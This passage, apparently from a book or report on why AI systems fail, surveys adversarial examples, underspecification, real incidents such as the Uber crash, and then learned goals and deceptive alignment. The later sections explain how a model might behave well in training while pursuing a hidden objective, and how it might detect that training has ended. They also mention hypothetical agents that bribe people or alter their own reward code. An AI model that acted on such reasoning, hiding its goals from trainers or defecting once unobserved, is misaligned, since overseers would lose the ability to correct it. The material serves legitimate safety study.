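$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

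Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all images. If ear shape averages 0.8 on this scale and an attacker can shift it by only 0.1, the average stays at 0.7 or more. If a faint texture averages 0.3 and the attacker can shift it by 0.5, the average can fall to −0.2 and indicate the wrong animal, so the texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ear shape over texture.

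To test whether real networks depend on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. They took a training image, for example of a dog, and chose a new class for it, such as "cat". In one version they chose the class at random, and in the other by a fixed rule that sent every dog to the same class.
2. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the image as a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
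3. They labelled it "cat" and did the same with the rest of the images.
4. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

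CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. A network that had seen dogs labelled as cats could still recognise real cats, so the tiny alterations contained information about cats. The fixed-rule version is stronger evidence, despite its lower score. Gabriel Goh showed that with random classes, a little information from the visible features can leak through. Under the fixed rule, the visible features point to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on ears and tails would have misclassified the test photographs.

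The result also suggests that an altered image fools several networks at once because they have all found the same faint patterns. But Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use these patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. People can also sometimes make sense of the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which label a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw.

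When a network misclassifies an altered image, the cause is not in the code. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on the altered version of each image that causes the largest error, instead of on the original. Developers have to decide which alterations should not change the network's answer, and that decision adds a requirement that was missing when the network was trained only to match the labels.

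### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data often fail in different ways, even though the shortcuts and faint textures are in the data itself. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but rely on different features. Which model the engineers get can depend on choices that nobody thinks of as design decisions, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights.

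Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. The number of infected people $I$ grows through new infections at a transmission rate $\beta$, and shrinks as people recover after an average of $D$ days. With a population of $N$, of whom $S$ can still catch the disease:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

Early on, almost everyone can catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early data can be used to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. If the difference is 0.2 per day, the values $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ fit, and so do $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. About 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 4.5% with the second. A fitting program returns one pair or the other depending on its starting values. More early data would hardly help, but a study of how long patients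 stay infectious would show which pair is right.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image recognition by training 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large, and a copy's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the pixelated images.

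They found similar differences in medical systems. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease performed alike on photographs from the types of camera used in training, but performed differently on photographs from a new type. A hospital that bought one copy could not have told from the standard test how well it would work with the new type of camera.

The random seed cannot explain most of the loss in accuracy. Average accuracy on the pixelated images was only 19.7%. All 50 networks had lost more than 50 points, and the differences between them were small by comparison. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed yields only a few of the models that training could produce, so the true range of accuracy may be wider.

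Retraining a model with new random seeds can help an investigator explain a failure. If every copy makes the same mistake, the data or the objective probably encourages it. If only some do, training did not determine whether the model would make the mistake, and engineers can add a stress test for the behaviour they need and choose a copy that passes. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that choosing a copy this way need not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test.

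### Google Photos, a health score and a test car

In June 2015, Google's Photos app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Google apologised but did not explain the mistake. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* offers two guesses. The training set may have contained too few dark-skinned faces, or the objective may have been wrong, because a standard loss function (the score that training minimises) counts calling a person a gorilla as no worse than confusing two breeds of dog. Adding photographs of dark-skinned people would address the first problem, and penalising such mistakes more heavily would address the second. Nobody outside Google could check either guess, because they had neither the data nor the model. In 2018 *WIRED* reported that Google had stopped the app from using the label at all, which prevents the insult but does not fix its cause.

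*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program gave each patient a risk score, and the health system in the study automatically selected those in the top 3% for the care programme. The researchers had the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, although the program did not use race as an input.

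The manufacturer had trained the program to predict next year's medical costs, and it did that well for both Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because of barriers to care and, possibly, the way doctors treated them. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick White one, even with better data about costs.

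Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs in the same way on different labels and compared the patients each placed in its top 3%:

| What the program predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
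| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients above the cut-off, is larger, but it comes from a simulation and not from a repaired program. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation could use the patients' actual health, which a program can only predict.

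The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Like the corridor robot's step bonus, the original label was a specification fault, although cost was a reasonable choice of label for a programme that aimed partly to save money, and much of the industry had made the same choice.

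The third case killed someone. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the automated driving system. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her:

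| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |

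Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. Classifying her as a pedestrian immediately might not have been enough, because the system assigned no goal, such as crossing, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict their movement only from their speed, and only while the classification stayed the same.

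Even after the system registered an emergency, it held back planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. If the strongest braking allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the system would sound a warning and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. Within its braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. It had more than enough time to stop when the system first detected her, but not by the time the system correctly predicted her path.

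The classifications probably came from a trained model, while engineers wrote the rules about tracking history, crosswalks and delayed braking. Those rules apparently worked as designed, so neither coding errors nor too little training data would fully explain the crash.

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with the complacency that automation tends to produce. It also lists the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB considered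 errors normal in a system still under development and asked what Uber had done to make them survivable, much as Leveson asked why nothing had enforced a safety constraint.

### Standards and databases for failures without faults

Engineers who maintained learning systems had already noticed how much could go wrong outside the learning code. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described these problems as technical debt, the extra work that programmers' shortcuts create later. They argued that data dependencies are harder to trace than code dependencies, because a compiler can list what a program calls but not where each input comes from.

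In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a company introduces new product numbers and keeps the old ones as an extra input during the transition. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills them in, and the predictions get worse. The deletion was sensible, and a test of the deleted code would have passed. Sculley and colleagues summed up the difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because the weights depend on all the inputs together and a change to one input can alter the effect of the others.

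Car makers needed a way to handle such problems before an accident. Their existing safety standard, ISO 26262, addresses malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448, published in preliminary form in 2019 and in full in 2022, covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed, such as low sun blinding a camera or a driver misusing a feature in a predictable way. It classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers redesign the system to address known hazards and test widely to find unknown ones. Uber should have treated pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk as a known hazard.

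The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, collects reports of AI failures. Aviation has long required incident reports with an analysis of causes, but the database has to rely on what journalists and others publish. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) introduced a scheme that records the goal of the system in each incident, the methods behind it and the technical causes of the failure. The goal is nearly always public, the methods often are and the causes seldom are. Annotators therefore draw on similar incidents and their own expertise, and mark each label as "known" or "potential".

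In one incident, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic, Facebook translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotators labeled the causes "distributional bias" and "limited training data", partly because a news report said that Arabic's many dialects make it difficult for machine translation. The inference is reasonable, but only Facebook could have checked it. When the paper appeared, the scheme covered about 12% of the database, and about half the labels were marked only as "potential". So a count of causes from this collection would partly measure what experts expect to go wrong.

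Better records from developers would reduce the guesswork. In *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, recommends standard forms for developers to record what their data and models are for and what they assumed. In the Obermeyer case, an entry reading "we use cost to stand for need" would have given a reviewer an assumption to question.

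### Ordinary defects and products that never worked

Learning systems also contain plenty of ordinary bugs. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues examined 1,059 items from code repositories and a programmers' question site and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They found faults such as inputs of the wrong shape, unsuitable loss functions, missing preprocessing and incorrect use of graphics processors or software libraries. They then asked 21 other practitioners about 15 categories of fault, 13 of which at least half the respondents had encountered.

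The study's sources favour problems that programmers notice and discuss, so it doesn't show what share of harmful incidents begins with a bug, but it does show that investigators should rule out bugs before blaming the data. Suppose engineers scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 during training, but the app passes the network raw values from 0 to 255. The network will do well in the laboratory and badly on customers' phones, which looks like distribution shift. The engineers could find the mistake in minutes by running one photograph through both the training code and the app's code and comparing the pixel values that reach the network.

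*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that biased data are a less serious problem than the tank story suggests. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, a classifier found cars with 57% accuracy in one image collection and 36% in another. The drop was large, but the classifier had clearly learned something about cars. The article argues that wrong objectives are more worrying because no amount of extra data corrects them. The health-risk score had a wrong objective.

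In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues argued more broadly that critics and regulators too readily assume that AI products work and then debate whether their effects are fair or safe. Many products fail at their basic task. The paper's categories of failure include impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and false claims about what a product can do.

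A system that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces may have had two problems, one in its training data and one in the task itself. It did well at separating ID photographs of criminals from photographs of other people, but most of the second group came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, so the network may have learned where a photograph came from. An engineer could fix that by collecting both sets from one source. But if faces do not reveal criminality, the repaired system would have nothing left to learn, and the fault would lie in the decision to build it.

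More recent figures show the growth in incidents more clearly than their causes. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 233 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The increase partly reflects wider use of AI and closer press attention. The entries also include fake intimate images and frauds, in which the software often did what its user wanted, so the total is not a count of malfunctions.

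## 2016–2022: a correct reward can still teach the wrong goal

A classifier that relies on a shortcut mislabels a picture, but a system that takes a long series of actions can do more damage with one, because it may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied success in training. Between 2016 and 2022, AI safety researchers worked out how this could happen and then produced it in small experiments. They built on a distinction drawn some years earlier by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

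### Yudkowsky's two kinds of failure

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) divided failed attempts to build a beneficial AI into two loose categories. In a philosophical failure, the builders aim at the wrong thing, so even complete success would help nobody. One of the paper's examples was programmers who sincerely believe in a political system and build a machine to impose it. In a technical failure, the machine doesn't work the way its builders think it does, though it "faithfully executes as you programmed it".

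So a technical failure in Yudkowsky's sense is not an implementation error. His examples were the story of the tank classifier, which he admitted might be apocryphal, and a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and movements, then building the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky pointed out that a network trained on smiling faces might respond as strongly to a tiny drawing of one. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it passes every test, but once it is powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

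In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) responded to a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter, complaining that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one particular kind of neural network. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of facial expressions that was more accurate than any human and would not be fooled by tiny pictures. The adversarial examples of 2013 are some evidence against this, though they don't show that a far better recogniser would fail too.

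Another critic disputed that such a machine would be intelligent at all. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* considers an AI that makes people happy by forcibly rewiring their brains, and says most people would take such a suggestion from a human as a sign of insanity. Yudkowsky's chapter had an answer to this, close to the one Bostrom later gave. The code is the AI, so programmers are not handing it to a separate AI that could return it if it looked wrong.

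In Hibbard's design, people still chose the source of the machine's values. Yudkowsky and others later asked whether training could produce a goal that nobody had chosen.

### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

The idea circulated informally for years. *Mesa optimization*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, traces a version to a mailing-list thread by Wei Dai and dates a fuller account, Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, to about 2016. The forum is a website where researchers post and discuss work on alignment, and Arbital was a site for explanatory articles, many by Yudkowsky.

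The article starts from evolution. Natural selection favoured DNA that made copies of itself, and in one species it produced brains that could plan. For a long time, the goals those brains pursued correlated with having descendants. Then people began to accumulate and share knowledge, their circumstances changed, and their goals no longer reliably led to more copies of their DNA. Arbital calls an optimizer that arises inside another optimization process a daemon, and suggests ways to prevent one, such as keeping the optimization weak or searching only among systems too simple to contain a daemon.

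Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, turned this into a framework for machine learning. They dropped the term "daemon" because it made the process sound human. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The person who designed a bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap is not, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything.

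The learning algorithm is the base optimizer, and the reward or other score it tries to raise is the base objective. If training produces a network that itself searches for good plans, the network is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"), and the objective it uses in that search is its mesa-objective. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\pi$ for its policy, the relationship is

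$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

The left-hand formula gives the weights whose policy earns the most reward. The right-hand formula gives the policy that does best on the network's own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training scores only the network's behavior, so $O_{\text{mesa}}$ does not appear on the left.

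Hubinger and colleagues call the match between the designers' intentions and the base objective outer alignment, and the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective inner alignment. Their example of an inner failure is a cleaning robot that tries to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. In training it keeps the floors clean, but if it later gets the chance, it scatters the dust so that it can sweep again. A robot that tries to get dust into its vacuum cleaner would also do well in training, until it found that it could vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

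They also explain why training might produce a mesa-optimizer when nobody asked for one. Suppose training has a budget of $P$ units of optimization and the system will face $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training can prepare habits for each kind in advance, but that splits its effort $N$ ways. Or it can spend $f(x)$ units building a system that does $x$ units of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. The total effort available in each situation is

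$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose training has $P = 10{,}000$ units of optimization, and building a system whose own search supplies $x$ units uses up $f(x) = x^2$ of them. The rest is divided equally among the kinds of situation the system will face. With 10 kinds, the best choice is $x = 5$, and the system's search supplies 5 of the roughly 1,000 units applied to each situation. With 100 kinds, the best choice is $x = 50$, and search supplies 50 of 125. Building a system that searches is therefore more useful when tasks are more varied. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. A very important one is that situations don't overlap. Real situations do, so a habit that training prepares for one often works in another.

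### The argument for deceptive alignment

A robot that scatters dust shows that it has the wrong goal as soon as it gets the opportunity. Hubinger and colleagues were more worried about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training because it has worked out what training rewards, but still has a different objective. Their argument depends on five premises, and they list the last three as formal conditions.

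1. Training produces a mesa-optimizer.
2. Its mesa-objective differs from the base objective. Training selects on behaviour, and many objectives lead to the same behaviour in the training situations.
3. The mesa-objective covers what happens after later changes to the weights, and not just the current episode.
4. The system can model the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and has an idea of what that objective is.
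5. It expects the threat of modification to end, because training will stop or because it can do something to stop it.

If all five hold, misbehaving in training is a poor way for the system to achieve its objective, because the training algorithm would change its weights and the changed system might no longer pursue that objective.

In a small example, a robot on a grid of nine squares has five runs. The reward is for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B on as many runs as possible. The first two runs are training, and if the robot goes to B on either of them, the training algorithm modifies it to go to A on every later run. The robot therefore reaches B only once if it goes there on the first run, but three times if it goes to A on both training runs and to B on the rest.

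The robot has to know when training ends to do this well. Hubinger and colleagues note that a robot that cannot tell the runs apart might still gamble by going to B at random. If it does so with probability $p$ on each run, its expected number of visits to B is

$$p + (1-p)\,p + 3p\,(1-p)^2$$

This is highest at $p = 5/9$ (about 0.56), a little below the 0.61 that Hubinger and colleagues give. Gambling at this rate yields only 1.13 visits instead of 1, and about 80% of the time the robot exposes itself by going to B in at least one of the two training runs. In this example, hiding the end of training removes most of the advantage of deception. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that designers could hide it completely from a capable system. The real world differs from a simulation in many small ways, and a system might look for something that is hard to fake, such as the solution to a code-breaking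 problem that was too difficult to solve during training.

The premises are not equally well supported. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage an objective that extends across weight updates, and think it most plausible when the task requires planning from one episode to the next. They find it easier to see how a system could learn about its training, since a program that forecasts technology share prices, for example, might need to read about current AI methods. A reasonable forecaster should also give some probability to training ending, as it should for any state of affairs.

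"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes pressures against deception. Watching for a chance to defect uses computation that an honest system could spend on the task, and training might correct the objective before the system understands enough to hide it. The paper calls its analysis speculative and says that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. It reports no experiments, and nobody had a definition of "optimizer" precise enough to test whether a given network was one.

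### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues avoided that difficulty by studying behaviour. In CoinRun, the video game behind the corridor example, an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

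The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues didn't ignore the coin altogether, since it missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. But in DeepMind's replication, Shah and colleagues found that agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. Both groups found that a little variety in the coin's position during training helped a lot. Langosco and colleagues saw an improvement from moving the coin in 2% of levels, and Shah and colleagues found that placing it anywhere in the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent seek coins everywhere.

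Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. The agent went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. The agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

In another version of the maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. After training, the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, but the agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. A person asked to fetch "the same thing as before" might well have chosen the line.

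The keys-and-chests task shows that an agent can learn to treat a step towards a goal as the goal itself. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

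Langosco and colleagues also examined what the CoinRun agent had learned. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates rose near the end of a level and peaked just to the left of the final wall, and showing the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to move right, so it is a simplification to say that a system has one learned goal. Even a critic that valued the coin correctly might not have produced an actor that fetched it.

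### What makes it a goal

Langosco and colleagues distinguished agents with the wrong goal from agents that had broken down by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent is heading for some destination, and the second is that it is following fixed responses that serve no destination. If the reward is low but the first explanation makes the path more probable, they call the failure goal misgeneralization. In a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent was goal-directed when it walked neatly to the place where the goal used to be, compared with 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in bigger worlds because it needs a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each.

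Shah and colleagues gave a looser definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. A system is capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if it already does that task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal.

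They illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights by watching Alice choose. Her scoring rule subtracts 1 for each unit of cost, 5 for each stop and 3 for flying at night. The assistant looks for any rule that reproduces her past choices and happens to find one that adds 1 for each unit of cost, subtracts 5 for each stop and adds 2 for flying at night. The first three rows below show one of the choices it learned from. The last two show a new choice, invented for illustration.

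| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both rules pick the first flight, so the assistant has a perfect record. But when given the new choice, it books an expensive night flight. Correcting the three numbers would make it choose well, so it has the ability and lacks only the right goal.

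Their language-model example involved Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers prompted it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 and to ask the user for any values it didn't know. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but it asked redundant questions when there were none. Told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the right answer only after the user replied. The prompt had told it to give the value once it knew all the variables, but every example included a question before the answer.

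The test did not change Gopher's weights, so the ten examples served as its training. The definition counts "ask at least one question" as a goal because it concerns only what the system does. Some readers will find that too broad and see the behavior as a pattern of dialogue rather than a goal.

Shah and colleagues were more doubtful about InstructGPT. OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had seen mostly innocent questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the feedback may have been at fault for rewarding such advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers had been inconsistent. It is impossible to tell from the model's answer alone which explanation is right.

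### The forum and the laboratories

Much of this research began as blog posts. Matthew Barnett suggested the keys-and-chests task on the Alignment Forum in 2019, and Hubinger suggested the cheese maze there in 2020. AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms teams of volunteers around research questions, brought Langosco and several co-authors together. They first called the failure an "objective robustness failure", then adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" from Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

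Shah's team at DeepMind had material that a volunteer group could not easily get. It could use Gopher, which was not public, and a colleague told the team about the agent from an unrelated DeepMind project that kept following a partner who led it the wrong way. That case is valuable because nobody designed it to fail, whereas Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their other examples to show failure.

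The setting also shaped what people looked for. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, describes the aim of AI existential safety as preventing risks comparable to human extinction, and the forum's writers often reasoned backwards from such outcomes. For instance, Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant whose learned goal is to get people to click "merge" on its code, so it steals billions of dollars and bribes them to click. They call the story quite implausible as written but say they know of no technical reason that rules out a catastrophe of this kind.

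Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, writing from outside this circle, criticised the wider safety literature in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They examined real incidents and argued that a vocabulary built around departures from the designer's intent captures only some of what goes wrong, and leaves out much about the organisations that deploy a system and the people affected by it. The investigation of Uber's test car supports their argument, since a theory of learned goals would have contributed little to it. But their criticism concerns what the theory leaves out, and doesn't change the finding that the agent in CoinRun runs past the coin.

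### Does a trained system seek reward?

Many people on the forum had assumed that a sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement would try to get as much reward as possible. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher on the forum, disputed this. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it preferred to receive the reward and go without the pizza. Turner argued that training does not generally produce such agents, because reward shapes the policy but need not become its goal.

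The mathematics of a common training method makes the point clearer. After an action $a$ in state $s$ earns reward $R$, a simple policy-gradient algorithm changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the steps. The gradient gives the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward only decides how far to go. Suppose a policy has one weight $w$ and moves right with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, which is 50% when $w = 0$. It moves right and earns 1 point. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the weight rises by $0.4 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, and the probability rises to 55%. The policy now moves right more often, but the calculation has put nothing in it that represents points. If a coin and a wall were both in view, the same kind of update could strengthen a response to either.

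Other forum members replied that a system can also plan by predicting reward and choosing the actions that bring the most, and that such a system does seek reward. Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay concerned methods such as policy gradients, which don't use an explicit model of the environment. There was also some confusion over terms, because the training algorithm does search for policies that earn more reward, whatever those policies pursue. *Two notions of a goal* separates the target states that guide an agent's actions from the success metrics that guide its learning. After training, the agent still acts but no longer learns, whereas people do both at once.

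The formula shows that reward-seeking is not automatic, but does not rule it out. A policy that sought reward would do well in training, so the updates would strengthen it like any other successful policy. Shah's partner-following agent supports Turner's view, since it received its past reward as an input and kept following its partner as the penalties mounted. The systems that went from minor specification gaming to altering their own reward code are evidence against it. An investigator can therefore learn from the reward function what training reinforced, but needs separate tests to find out what the system now pursues.

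Turner also objected to dividing alignment into outer and inner problems. CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, summarized his objection in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023). The plan he criticized has three steps: express what people want almost perfectly in a loss function, train on it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing it. Turner argued that each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. An owner who teaches a dog with biscuits does not need a rule for giving biscuits that expresses everything they want from the dog, and does not want the dog to care only about that rule.

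Hubinger and colleagues had partly allowed for this. They noted that designers might avoid the inner problem by preventing mesa-optimizers, and that an imperfect objective might then be safe more often, because the trained system would not optimize it to extremes. Turner's objection is a good argument against the three-step plan, but a weaker one against using the distinction to diagnose a failure that has already happened.

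### Counting goals

In the second premise of their argument for deceptive alignment, Hubinger and colleagues reasoned that many objectives fit the training data but few match the base objective everywhere, so a mesa-optimizer that does well in training most likely has a different objective. If such a system comes to understand its training, its objective may become fixed, because its good behaviour gives the training algorithm nothing to correct. Later writers used similar counting arguments to predict scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims to gain power later.

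Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) because it would also prove that neural networks cannot generalize. If a network trains on 10 of 20 pictures, each a cat or a dog, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to label the other 10. All of them are consistent with perfect results in training, but only one is entirely right. If each were equally likely, a network would average 50% on new pictures. Real networks do far better, so something other than the number of possibilities determines what they learn.

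Hubinger replied that one should count the programs or weight settings that training could reach, not the input–output functions. Many more weight settings produce a simple rule than an arbitrary list of answers, which explains why networks generalize. The 2019 paper had already suggested that some wrong objectives will be simpler than the right one, and that a deceptive system needs a shorter description because it can look up what its trainers want instead of storing it.

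That reply abandons the bare count and relies on a claim about which programs training favours, which has to be tested by experiment. In the maze with the yellow gem, a small example, the two obvious candidates for the learned goal were colour and shape. A count would have predicted an even split, but the agent chose colour 89% of the time. However, Belrose and Pope's argument does not show that training prefers the intended goal either, and in CoinRun training did not prefer it.

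These agents went to the wrong place as soon as researchers moved the coin or the cheese, and as far as anyone could tell, none of them was deceptive. The experiments therefore support the claim that a learned goal can differ from the rewarded one. They did not test the premises about long-range objectives and knowledge of training, which were left to later work on language models.

### Is it only missing data?

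The CoinRun failure can be described more simply as a result of underspecified training data, like that of the image classifiers that passed the same test and then behaved differently. Langosco and colleagues agree that this description fits both the coin and cheese experiments.

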